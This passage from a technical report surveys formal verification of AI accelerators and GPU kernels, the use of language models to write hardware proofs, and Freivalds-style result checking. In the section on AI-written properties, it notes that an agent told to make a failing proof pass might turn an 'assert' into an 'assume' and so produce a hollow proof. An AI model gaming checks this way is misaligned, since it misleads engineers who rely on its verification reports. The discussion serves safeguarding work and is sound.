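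Verifying floating-point units takes more human help. Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025), in *Formal that "Floats" High*, verified an open-source adder against a reference circuit. They split the proof into one lemma for aligning the numbers and another for adding and rounding. The tool found that the adder sometimes chose the wrong number as the larger when both had the same exponent. The researchers fixed this and a second fault, then planted eight more to test the method, which caught them all. Their theorem covers only ordinary numbers, so it omits subnormals, which different generations of AMD hardware handle differently.

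Among earlier work, Mohanty and colleagues also list a 2024 project that applied equivalence checking to a dot-product unit of the kind used for AI, using proprietary reference models. Chip makers may well have verified more of their arithmetic than they have published, but outsiders can't build on a proof without seeing its specification.

### From one element to any number

Verifying a large accelerator is easier than one might expect from its tens of billions of transistors. One megabyte of on-chip memory needs about 50 million transistors, at six per bit, but a single rule describes its behavior: a read returns the last value written to that address. Much of the remaining circuitry is repeated. Gemmini's array has 256 identical processing elements, and Petrie and Aarne count 192 streaming multiprocessors in an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

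Induction can turn a proof about one copy into a proof about any number of them. Take a column of processing elements in which element i holds a fixed weight wᵢ. In clock cycle t it receives an input aᵢ(t) from the side and a running total sᵢ₋₁(t) from the element above. One cycle later it passes on

sᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ₋₁(t) + wᵢaᵢ(t)

Suppose a solver has proved this equation for a single element. The controller feeds x₁ to the first element in cycle 0, x₂ to the second in cycle 1, and so on, so that aᵢ(i − 1) = xᵢ. The total entering at the top is zero. The claim is that in cycle i, the total leaving element i is

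sᵢ(i) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wᵢxᵢ

For i = 0 both sides are zero. If the claim holds for element i − 1, the equation gives

sᵢ(i) = sᵢ₋₁(i − 1) + wᵢaᵢ(i − 1) = (w₁x₁ + … + wᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁) + wᵢxᵢ

and the claim holds for element i too. The solver does no more work for 16,000 elements than for 16. The one limit is overflow. With signed 8-bit inputs and 32-bit totals, no product exceeds 2^14 in size, so a column of up to 131,071 elements cannot overflow.

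The argument also holds only if every element's output is wired to the right neighbour and every input arrives in the right cycle. Gao and colleagues reason that their proof for one Gemmini element certifies all the others because they are identical. This is correct for the individual elements, but the proofs they list do not include one for the connected array.

The controller that runs Gemmini's matrix instructions has no such repetition, and it took far longer to process. The tool extracted and simplified the description of a processing element in 1.3 seconds, but took almost an hour and a half for the controller. The controller's description began at nearly a million lines, and simplification removed 24 per cent of it, compared with 93 per cent of the processing element's.

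### Where shared memory breaks the pattern

The induction works because each element depends only on the one above it. The elements could instead fetch their own inputs from a shared memory that handles one request per cycle. Then, if another part of the chip were using the memory in cycle 0, x₂ might arrive a cycle late, and the second element would multiply its weight by whatever value was already on the wire.

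Designers prevent this by making elements wait for their data. The cycle in which element i finishes then depends on every other request to the memory, so the equation, which assumes fixed cycle numbers, no longer applies. A tool that tries to track all the requests together soon has too many combinations to check, a problem engineers call state explosion. If each of 192 blocks can be in just four waiting states, there are 4^192, or about 10^115, combinations.

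The usual remedy is to prove that the memory handles every request correctly, however many blocks send requests, and then prove that each block works with any memory that does so. One proof then covers all identical blocks again. But someone has to find the right statement of what the memory guarantees, and on a GPU that statement is complicated.

### Threads, caches and the order of events

An Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and chooses in each cycle which warps issue instructions. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) cites Nvidia's documentation that its GPUs issue machine instructions (SASS) in order, without predicting branches or executing speculatively. Unlike a proof for a modern CPU, a proof for such a GPU would not have to show that the chip correctly discards instructions executed after a wrong prediction.

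The proof would have to hold whichever warp the scheduler chooses, and also show that the scheduler never leaves a warp waiting forever. In some programs, one thread keeps reading a memory location until another thread changes it. If the scheduler never runs the other thread, the program hangs.

Memory accesses can take effect out of order even when instructions do not. Suppose thread 0 writes 1 to a location x that held 0, both threads wait for each other at a barrier, and thread 1 then reads x. Thread 1 should get 1, even if an old copy of x is still in a cache. A memory model specifies which values a read may return, and PTX has an official one.

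*A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (2019) turned the English rules into axioms. It also defined a translation from C++ synchronisation to PTX for compilers to use, tested it with an automatic tool, and proved in Coq (now Rocq) that it is sound for programs of any size. NVIDIA's *Atomics Application Binary Interface* cites this proof for the translation that compilers should follow. *Mixed-Proxy Extensions for the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* extends the axioms to memory accesses through special caches that the hardware does not automatically keep up to date.

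This excellent work on the contract between compilers and the chip does not establish that any chip satisfies the contract. Someone would still have to prove that the real caches, including their queues and half-finished transfers, never return a value that violates the axioms.

A comparable proof exists for a research GPU designed inside Rocq. It shows that the processor core implements its ISA, then combines the core with a specification of the memory system. Under the combined theorem, a program without data races behaves as though its memory operations took place one at a time. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes, and nothing fixes the order. Because the design has adjustable parameters, the proof covers a family of GPUs. The proof is the best evidence so far that theorem proving can be applied to this kind of chip, though a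 commercial GPU has many features that a research design can leave out.

### Networks, memory chips, links and firmware

For the rest of a commercial AI accelerator, there appear to be no public proofs at all, although some of the methods exist.

The on-chip network should deliver every message once, unaltered and to the right place. It must never deadlock, which happens when two messages each occupy a buffer that the other needs. A standard way to prevent this is to number the buffers so that a message only waits for one with a higher number. That argument works for a regular network of any size. Gao and colleagues expect that their extraction method would find nothing to simplify in a network that can change its routes, because routing logic computes no numbers. They proved, for all addresses and values, that their simplified description of how Gemmini copies data matches the one extracted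 from the RTL, but they only tested the complete sequences that move data in and out, by comparing them with a simulator.

Formal proof can cover only part of how high-bandwidth memory behaves. The memory controller is a digital circuit, so engineers could verify that it observes the required delays and refreshes every row on time. Whether a cell then keeps its charge depends on physics, as Rowhammer showed. A proof about the accelerator therefore has to assume that the memory returns what the chip stored, or that its error-correcting code detects when it does not.

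Links between chips, like a guarantee processor's network interface, are hard to verify because they involve separate clocks and messages that can arrive damaged or twice. On the software side, the model by Koska and colleagues covers one GPU that runs its kernels in sequence. To include other machines, it would need rules for the order in which data arrives over the link and when that data becomes visible in the GPU's memory. This is a large omission because training a large model uses thousands of linked GPUs.

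The management cores are the only part of an Nvidia GPU that resembles processors people have already verified. They are small RISC-V cores, so the methods used on Ibex should work on them if Nvidia opened the design. These cores would be a sensible place to start, because one of them, the GPU System Processor, can reach the memory controllers, and faulty firmware on it could undermine a guarantee about any other part of the chip.

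### Proving the kernels

Verification of the software that runs on accelerators has advanced much faster than verification of the hardware. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) presents Volta, a tool that proves that two GPU kernels compute the same function, so an engineer can check an optimised kernel against a simple one. According to the abstract published by SPLASH (2026), a programming conference, Volta is the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It handles matrix multiplication, convolutions and several forms of attention, the central operation in modern language models.

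Recent kernels are harder to verify because some warps load data while others calculate. If a warp can read a result before the matrix unit has finished, the answer depends on which happens first. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that verifies such kernels. The tool first proves that the barriers impose the same order of events in every possible execution. It then looks for data races and for memory that a kernel releases too early. If it finds neither, every execution computes the same result, and the tool compares that result with the result of a reference PyTorch program.

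The researchers tested the verifier on 189 configurations of kernels from 12 widely used libraries and compilers. It verified 105, usually in seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. Another 17 used features it does not support, two differed from their references, and one exceeded the limits on the analysis. Several of its reports led to fixes in production libraries. One of the flawed kernels, from the library FlashMLA, had passed all 1,534 of its tests. When the researchers inserted a delay at the point where the flaw could take effect, the kernel gave wrong answers on 637 of them.

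SentryWard requires fixed input sizes and branches that do not depend on the data. It extends earlier tools that each cover part of the problem. GPUVerify and Faial check for data races, and WEFT checks synchronisation that uses an older kind of barrier. *AccelSync* (2026) addresses a related problem on accelerators that pass data through a pipeline, where a missing barrier lets one stage overtake another.

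Koska and colleagues chose a more general and much more laborious method. They defined in Lean what a PTX program may do, including the memory model, and proved kernels correct one by one with help from several AI models. Their examples include attention and a pipeline of three kernels. The proofs take 34,034 lines for 454 instructions, about 75 lines each, and half of those lines concern a single matrix multiplication of 98 instructions. They wrote the kernels by hand to keep them simple. Optimised compiler output would be harder to verify, though each line of proof takes less effort as AI systems improve.

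All these results rest on assumptions about the chip.

| Work | What it proves | What it assumes about the levels below |
|---|---|---|
| *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* | Two kernels compute the same function | The chip runs PTX correctly, without some of the effects in the full memory model |
| Wu and colleagues | A kernel has no races and matches its reference | Writes become visible to all threads at once; arithmetic is exact |
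| Koska and colleagues | A kernel that finishes gives the specified result | ptxas and the chip implement PTX correctly, including its memory model; arithmetic is exact; the kernel has no undefined behaviour |
| *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* | C++ synchronisation keeps its meaning in PTX | The chip obeys the PTX memory model |

Exact arithmetic is a large assumption. Under it, one could prove in Lean that a kernel returns 1 + 2^−23 for the sum discussed earlier, even though the V100 returns 1. Koska and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a kernel must compute the right function before its rounding errors are worth studying. This is reasonable for finding bugs, but a guarantee about an AI model's actual output would also need the rounding analysis they leave out.

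The assumption about visible writes might be easier to remove. SentryWard checks that a kernel has no data races, and the GPU designed in Rocq guarantees simple memory behaviour for race-free programs. If both results applied to the same instruction set, they could almost be combined.

### From the AI model to machine instructions

A verified kernel still has to be compiled by ptxas, which nobody outside Nvidia can inspect. Wu and colleagues found a kernel that left out a necessary wait. The program worked because Nvidia's compiler happened to insert one, though the PTX rules didn't require it to. Koska and colleagues would prefer to verify SASS code directly, which would remove ptxas from the trusted base, but they cannot do this fully while SASS lacks documentation.

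Above the kernels, another layer of software divides an AI model into pieces that fit on the chip. Researchers have proved parts of this step for particular cases. Gao and colleagues used their extracted specification to generate a compiler for Gemmini. In simulation, two standard image-recognition networks compiled this way ran as fast as hand-written code. The specification's core arithmetic and data movement have proofs, but its final assembly does not, and operations such as convolution were only tested.

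Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, prove a whole family of programs correct at once. One family divides a matrix multiplication into tiles and loads them into a set of memory slots before they are needed. Let S be the number of slots and P the number of tiles that the program loads ahead. Let β be 1 if the threads wait for one another after using each tile, and 0 if they do not. The program never overwrites a tile that a slow thread is still reading if

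P ≤ S − 2 + β

For instance, with two slots and no extra wait, the program may not load ahead at all. Once the family has a proof, checking a particular design requires little more than a few inequalities like this one. However, Ding and Shang checked the order of events only for two warps and five steps, and they treated the arithmetic symbolically. The programs that ran complete layers of a language model were tested numerically rather than proved correct.

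### Designs that are open to inspection

Outsiders can try this on open hardware first. Gemmini is the most promising starting point because its integer arithmetic avoids the dispute over rounding and a proof for its processing element already exists. The next steps would be to verify the array of connected processing elements by induction, then the controllers against a specification written independently of the RTL. Success would give the first complete proof for a realistic, though small, matrix accelerator.

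NVDLA, which Nvidia released in 2017, is closer to a commercial product. It runs trained models (inference) and has separate units for convolution, pooling and moving data. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that NVDLA's configuration module forwards requests without checking the sender's privileges, so its security also depends on the surrounding chip.

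Neither design has the thousands of threads that make a GPU difficult to verify. To tackle that problem, researchers could try verifying an open GPU based on RISC-V, such as Ventus, which Ding and Shang used in their simulations. They would need proofs about warp scheduling and shared caches. The theorems would not transfer to Nvidia's chips, but the methods might, and the project would give a much better estimate of the cost than anyone has now.

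### Isolation, arithmetic and everything else

How much of this work is necessary depends on the claim. The least demanding goal is isolation, for instance that no connection avoids the interlock, or that one customer's program cannot write to another's memory. The flexHEG method for counting operations needs the chip to forget everything when it restarts. Write Reset(s) for the state of the chip after a restart from state s. The requirement is

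Reset(s) = Reset(s′) for all states s and s′

This isolation equation does not involve rounding. The verifier can even replace every arithmetic unit with a box that returns arbitrary numbers. If isolation holds whatever the boxes return, it also holds for the real units, and the proof can leave out most of the chip's logic. The hard part is covering every path, including debugging ports and test circuits. Proving secrecy against someone who measures timing is harder still, because the proof may then have to include the arithmetic units.

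Verifying the arithmetic would mean proving that each matrix instruction returns the specified result for the numbers it receives. This is practical for a manufacturer that knows its own rounding rules, because an accelerator repeats the same arithmetic units. The proof would rule out design errors like the division fault in Intel's Pentium, but it would not guarantee a model's output, since the cache could still send the wrong numbers to a correct multiplier.

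A proof of full functional correctness would cover every instruction, warp, cache, link and piece of firmware, for any program. The kernel proofs could drop their assumptions about the chip only at this level, and even then only those about its digital design. For Nvidia's GPUs, such a proof would require the RTL and a complete specification of SASS. Nvidia has published neither, so nobody could begin without its cooperation.

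## Language models and automated reasoning in hardware proofs

The researchers who verified Ibex and its variant worked for about three years and found nearly all the helper facts by hand. An accelerator is far larger, so whether anyone attempts a proof about one will depend largely on how much labour it takes. For software, the labour required fell sharply during 2026, as language models began to produce millions of lines of proofs about compiled programs. The published results for circuits are much smaller.

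### Where the older tools stall

Much of hardware verification relies on satisfiability (SAT) solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To check an adder, a tool translates its gates into such a formula and adds the condition that the output is wrong. Any values the solver finds give an input on which the adder fails. If there are none, the adder is correct. Solvers such as Z3 extend the method to whole numbers and arrays.

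These solvers can often handle millions of variables, but they struggle with multipliers. Two multipliers that add their partial products in different orders may agree only at their final outputs, so the solver can't prove them equal one small piece at a time. Other arithmetic is easier to verify. In *Scalability Matters*, Müller, Nadeem and Drechsler split the arithmetic unit of a RISC-V processor into its individual instructions and broke each one down further. They showed that with this approach, the time and memory needed for verification grow only polynomially with the width of the numbers, and they verified an open-source unit at 32, 64 and 128 bits. Their result covers RISC-V's base instructions, which don't include multiplication.

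A processor's behaviour also depends on what happened in earlier clock cycles. A model checker can handle this by making a copy of the circuit's formula for each cycle. Write s₀, s₁, … for the circuit's successive states, Init for the condition on the starting state, T for the effect of one clock cycle and P for the property. The formula

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

has a solution exactly when the property can fail in cycle k. For a block of 100,000 gates, a search as far as cycle 110,000 would need a formula describing 11 billion gates, and it would still say nothing about cycle 110,001. Induction covers every cycle at once, but it needs helper facts.

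Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq can express more general arguments, like the induction over a column of any number of processing elements, but until recently a person had to supply most of the steps. Hardware and software verification researchers have also worked separately. Chien (2024) notes in *Bridging Hardware and Software Formal Verification* that the two fields share much of their theory, including SAT solving, but model hardware as circuits that move between states and software as sequences of commands.

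### Guessing the fact that closes a proof

Suppose 192 blocks of an accelerator take turns using a shared memory. A ring of 192 bits contains a single 1, which moves one place each clock cycle, and block i may use the memory while bit i is 1. An engineer wants to prove that blocks 1 and 2 never use the memory at the same time.

This is true, but simple induction fails to prove it. In a state where bits 192 and 1 are both 1, blocks 1 and 2 are not in conflict, so the property holds. One cycle later, the two 1s have moved to bits 1 and 2, and the property fails. The chip can never reach such a state, but the property does not exclude it. With k-induction, the tool would have to follow the two 1s around the whole ring, which takes k = 192.

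It is much easier to prove something stronger:

b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₉₂ = 1

where bᵢ is the value of bit i. The equation holds at the start, and moving every bit along one place doesn't change the sum. The induction now works with k = 1, for a ring of any length, and the original property follows immediately.

Finding a fact like this requires some idea of what the designer intended. A signal's name, a comment or a sentence in the manual often indicates this, and a language model can read all of these. An engineer can safely let the language model propose a hundred candidates, provided the model checker proves each one before using it, because a false candidate then wastes only some computing time.

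The same applies to proof scripts, the instructions that lead a proof assistant through an argument. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing them is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. AI also makes broken proofs easier to repair. According to a 2026 presentation from the Lean project, proofs of whole programs with Z3 were too brittle, since minor edits to the code could break them. An AI agent can rerun such a proof after every edit and look for a new argument when the old one fails.

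### A property that switches itself off

Language models also write the properties that the circuit has to satisfy, and here the checker offers much less protection.

When Mohanty and colleagues verified their floating-point adder, they also tried using a group of AI agents to write the properties to be proved. A lead agent read the design description and planned the properties. Another agent wrote them in SystemVerilog, using models such as GPT-5, and others criticised and corrected them. The system then ran the model checker, looked for parts of the circuit that no property covered and wrote more properties for them. A person stepped in when the agents could not settle on a correct set. The method needed fewer properties to cover the circuit when there was a trusted reference adder to compare against than when the properties alone had to define correct addition.

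Without a reference, mistakes are easy to make. Suppose a gate must stay closed after it receives an invalid signature, except during a reset, when the signals are meaningless. On many chips the reset signal is 0 during a reset and 1 in normal operation. If the language model reverses these values, the rule is suspended whenever the chip is running normally. The model checker will then report a valid proof that covers only the few cycles of the reset.

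In the notation used earlier for refinement, let A be the set of behaviours to which the property applies. The model checker has proved

B(circuit) ∩ A ⊆ S

A proof gets easier as its assumptions allow fewer inputs, and if they allow none, every circuit passes. Some restrictions are legitimate. Mohanty and colleagues, for example, tell the tool to assume that both adders receive the same exponents, because comparing their answers would otherwise be pointless. But in SystemVerilog, changing "assert" to "assume" makes the tool accept a property without proving it. An agent told to make a failing proof pass might make that change.

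Engineers can catch many empty properties automatically by using the tool to check whether the situation a property describes ever occurs, or by planting a fault in the circuit and seeing whether the proof fails, as Mohanty and colleagues did. But these tests can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

| What the language model writes | What can reject it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
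| Proof script | The proof checker | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Helper fact | The model checker, which proves it first | A false fact marked as an assumption |
| Repair to the circuit | The existing proofs, run again | A change in behaviour that no property covers |
| Property taken from a manual | Planted faults and tests for empty properties | A missing or misread requirement |
| Assumption about the surroundings | A proof about the neighbouring component, if one exists | An assumption that excludes inputs the chip will receive |
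| Model of an existing chip | Tests on the chip itself | Any difference that the tests miss |

The first row depends on a sound checker, and in 2026 people found faults in the software around one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in how Lean extracts part of a string. If the requested part starts far beyond the end of the string, Lean's logical definition returns an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. By evaluating the same expression both ways, the researchers proved that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step, so users can avoid this kind of problem by rejecting proofs that rely on compiled evaluation.

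In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran. AI agents that try huge numbers of proof steps are more likely than people to encounter such faults, which is a good reason to check important results with a second, independently written checker.

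### Millions of lines about compiled programs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic did the project with Theorem, a formal methods company. One of the researchers was Nickolai Zeldovich, who had helped develop Knox.

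The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by feeding it many random inputs. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Claude's proofs cover every input below 64 megabytes, not just a random sample. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they address whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

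An assertion can check for more than crashes, for example that decoding an encoded file returns the original. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca lists several such properties among those covered, including agreement with a reference implementation. Much of the specification was therefore already in the tests.

The total in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, works out at about 750,000 lines for each entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines. Nobody will read that much proof, but a sound checker makes reading it unnecessary. People still have to trust the proof checker, the statements taken from the tests, and the models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different version of the standard C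 library, and the theorems don't cover those versions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, which produced the Signal proof, also works on compiled code. Kohli and Chaudhuri describe more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million. The proof covers a small program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages, not all of Signal's library. Its trusted base includes Lean's checker, the formal statements of Signal's protections and the model of the machine instructions.

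The security company Zellic and its partner V12 worked on verifying programs for the x86 instruction set, which is much harder to model than RISC-V. They began in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on 30 October. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering complete runs of a Linux program, from when the operating system starts it until it exits. The program includes glibc, the usual C library on Linux, which executes about ten times as many different instructions before the main program begins as the simpler library in Anthropic's project. On the processor they used, glibc's routine for comparing two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the simpler library's version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 and 4.

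Every run that reaches the main program ends in one of the ways the theorem specifies. A run may also crash or get stuck before that point, although the theorem limits what it can do first. Leip lists several assumptions:

- the processor matches the one in the developers' virtual machine
- the operating system grants the program's requests for memory
- nothing outside the program interferes with it
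- nobody has changed glibc's optional settings.

The proof includes the assumption about the processor because glibc selects different routines for different processors. The assumption also makes the proof's limit unusually clear, because a chip might report the right model and still execute one of those 316 instructions incorrectly.

### First results on circuits

Harmonic's *Aristotle* presents a commercial system of the same name that applies this approach to Verilog as well as C. A deterministic compiler that contains no AI translates the circuit into Lean. An engineer can then describe a property in English, and the AI writes it as a theorem and searches for a proof, which Lean checks. The system reports each property as proved (with its assumptions), refuted (with a counterexample that the engineer can run), or unresolved. The compiler remains in the trusted base because, if it mistranslates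 a Verilog construct, Lean will check a proof about a different circuit.

Tensordyne, which designs AI chips, used Aristotle on the hardest block of one of its designs and found bugs that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles. At one gigahertz, the finished chip could reach that point in about a tenth of a millisecond. To find these bugs, a bounded search would need 110,000 copies of the circuit, and a simulation would need the right inputs. A Tensordyne engineer reports that Aristotle also compares the design with its written specification and points out ambiguities. This is the clearest sign so far that AI-written proofs can help with a commercial accelerator, but finding bugs in one block is much less than proving the whole chip correct.

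The DIII-D fusion laboratory used Aristotle to reproduce an algorithm from its plasma control system. Given one research paper and a 254-word prompt, Aristotle took four hours to write the algorithm in C, verify that the code was safe and generate an equivalent circuit in Verilog. The C program is the specification for the circuit, so any mistake in translating the paper into C would also appear in the circuit.

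Hasan and colleagues' study of Nvidia's open accelerator NVDLA shows how much of the preparatory work for a proof AI agents can do, though it produced no proof. The agents listed what needed protecting in the module that receives configuration commands, described how an attacker might misuse it, and wrote the tests. In simulation, they sent the module 31 requests. It forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator, confirming that it has no privilege check. It also accepted the remaining request, whose address belonged to no unit.

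Thirty-one requests are enough to expose a missing check, but showing that a repaired module blocks every unauthorised request would require a proof. Each request has 50 bits, so there are about 10^15 possible requests, even before counting the orders in which they could arrive. The request format would also have to be changed before the proof to include information about the sender, which it currently lacks.

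Hasan and colleagues also survey systems that generate properties from a circuit or its documentation, such as AutoSVA and STELLAR. They find that benchmarks for these systems still lack reliable ground truth. This makes scores hard to interpret. A tester can easily count how many generated properties compile and pass, but can't tell whether they are the right properties without an agreed list of what the circuit must do.

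### From machine code to RTL

Circuits are easier to reason about than programs in several ways. A block has a fixed number of bits, no compiler has rearranged it, and on a single clock its present state and inputs determine its next state. But a proof about a program can usually go through the instructions in order, while every register in a circuit may change in every cycle, so the helper facts in a circuit proof have to describe many parts of the circuit at once.

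Accelerators also do thousands of things at once, while Zellic's model covers only single-threaded programs. Better evidence comes from xv6, a small teaching operating system that runs on several processor cores at once. Researchers verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code in 102 days, including the time spent building their method. Their proof covers locks, interrupts, and devices that write directly to memory. It exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal RISC-V specification. But software can use locks to limit how its parts interact, whereas GPU designers would have to prove that the caches and memory network provide the orderly behaviour on which such locks depend.

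The effort of writing specifications has fallen much less than the effort of writing proofs. "The program does not crash" means much the same thing for all 123 libraries, and the tests supplied most of the rest of the specification. A circuit has a few equally general properties, such as never deadlocking or overflowing a buffer, and these are a sensible place to begin. But proving that a GPU computes the right results requires a complete account of its instructions and rounding, and nobody outside Nvidia has one for its chips. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* similarly reports that Claude needed little human help with the proofs, but that writing the definitions and statements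 people have to trust was harder.

Another Succinct project, SP1 Hypercube, is software that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. Its components, which Succinct calls chips, are sets of equations, not silicon. In October 2025, the company announced a joint effort to verify all the core chips. Gunton (2026) later explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system. Anyone who took the announcement to mean that the whole system had a proof would have been mistaken, even though the checker had worked correctly.

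Closed designs are less of an obstacle for manufacturers than for everyone else. Harmonic's system can run on a customer's own computers, so Nvidia could use something similar without showing its RTL to anyone. A rival state would then have to trust Nvidia that the proof exists and covers the right properties, and that trust is not enough for a treaty.

At 1,000 lines per second, the checker would need 50 hours for 180 million lines and more than 11 days for a billion. Many computers can share the work, and a proof about one block of an accelerator can cover all its identical copies, so the checking time adds expense but is not a fundamental barrier. Fonseca still names faster checking as one of the main improvements that Lean needs, and warns that AI companies currently subsidise the price of generating proofs. However, the RTL stops changing once the factory begins production, so the final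 hardware proof needs no further repairs.

### Irving's forecast for 2027

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who surveyed formal methods experts with Sarma, Steratore and Bhatt in June 2026, has forecast that major chips will be verified by 2027, with a caveat about specifications written by AI. This is less far-fetched than it would have seemed a year earlier, given the speed of the software projects. Zellic and V12 went from nothing to a proof about a real x86 program in about six weeks. If "verified" means that a manufacturer has proved many properties of its own design, the forecast could well come true. A complete proof for an AI accelerator by the end of 2027 looks much less likely, because it would need specifications that aren't yet public and proofs about caches and networks far larger than any published so far.

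AI could also write the missing specifications. A manufacturer might give the same manual to two AI systems, have each write a formal specification, and use a solver to find any instruction on which the two specifications differ. This would catch careless errors, but not a mistake both systems made because the manual was ambiguous, or a requirement the manual left out. Tests on real chips would help with the ambiguities, but a specification fitted to a chip would also include the chip's bugs.

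People can also read the specification, if it is short and clear enough. Succinct's reviewers found this much easier when each formal theorem appeared beside its statement in English. A careful reader can read the 700 lines of contract and models behind the *Granite* processor in a few days. A specification for a commercial GPU would be many times longer, and every proof that relied on it could succeed without revealing an error in it.

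## Checking results instead of trusting the chip

Result checking means testing whether an answer is right, with much less computation than producing it took and without trusting the machine that produced it. It can be done on a GPU's answers without a specification of the GPU's circuits. To check a division, for example, one can multiply the quotient by the divisor and see whether the result is the original number. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which is unusually easy to check.

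### Multiplying back

In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it sometimes divided wrongly. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, reported that a Pentium calculated

(4195835 / 3145727) × 3145727

as 4195579, which is 256 too low. Such errors were rare. Andreas Kaiser, whom Coe quotes, tried about 25 billion random divisions and found that only a few pairs of numbers gave wrong results. The errors were also small. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, proved that for numbers between 1 and 2 the worst error is of the order of 10^−5. Tests before sale can easily miss a fault like this, but multiplying back exposes a bad quotient as soon as it occurs. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, therefore suggested building such checks permanently into hardware and software.

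Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, had already given the idea a theory. Their checker takes a program P that should compute a function f, one input x, and a number k that sets the level of confidence. It has to meet two conditions:

- if P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 1 − 2^−k
- if P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker rejects P(x) with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

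If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may accept or reject. The checker must also be much faster than any program that computes f, since otherwise people could use its method and do without P.

A check covers only one answer, unlike a proof about P, which covers every input in advance. But a check works whatever caused the error, including a software bug, a stray particle or sabotage. Running P again would be a poor check because, although it would probably reveal an error caused by a stray particle, a Pentium with the division bug would give the same wrong quotient twice.

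### Freivalds' test

Suppose an accelerator receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. A checker picks a vector r of n random bits and compares A(Br) with Cr. Because Br is a vector, each step multiplies a matrix by a vector, and the checker never has to multiply two matrices.

If C = AB, the two results agree for every r. If C is wrong, at least one entry of D = AB − C is not zero. Call it Dⱼₖ. The j-th entry of Dr is

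Dⱼₖrₖ + (terms that do not involve rₖ)

If every bit of r except rₖ is fixed, the other terms have a fixed sum. Changing rₖ from 0 to 1 changes the total by Dⱼₖ, which is not zero, so at most one of the two equally likely values of rₖ can make the total zero. A wrong C therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and t independent trials with probability at most 2^−t.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published this test in 1977. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, put the cost of one trial at 3n(2n − 1) operations. Ordinary multiplication takes n²(2n − 1). For n = 8192, this gives

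multiplication: 8192² × 16,383 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 operations
one trial: 3 × 8192 × 16,383 ≈ 4.0 × 10^8 operations
twenty trials: ≈ 8.1 × 10^9 operations

Twenty trials take about 0.7 per cent of the work of the multiplication, and a wrong answer passes all of them with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million.

With whole numbers, a single trial can be enough. If the checker calculates modulo a prime p and picks the entries of r at random from 0 to p − 1, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/p. *Maverick* (2026) states this bound for finite fields in general. When A and B hold signed 8-bit numbers and n = 8192, no correct entry of C exceeds 2^27 in size. The checker can reject anything larger and use a prime just above 2^28, so that no error is a multiple of p. One trial then misses a wrong answer with probability at most about 1 in 270 million.

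The check needs so little arithmetic that moving the data takes most of the time. Three such matrices of 16-bit numbers occupy about 400 megabytes. At 800 gigabits per second, the rate that flexHEG's interlock should handle, they would take 4 milliseconds to reach the checker. An H100, which can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, would finish the multiplication in about 1.1 milliseconds. A checker outside the accelerator would therefore fall behind unless it had a much faster connection or checked only some of the products. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protected module that can apply Freivalds' test to a GPU's results, but warns that for small matrices the test may take more work than redoing the calculation inside the module.

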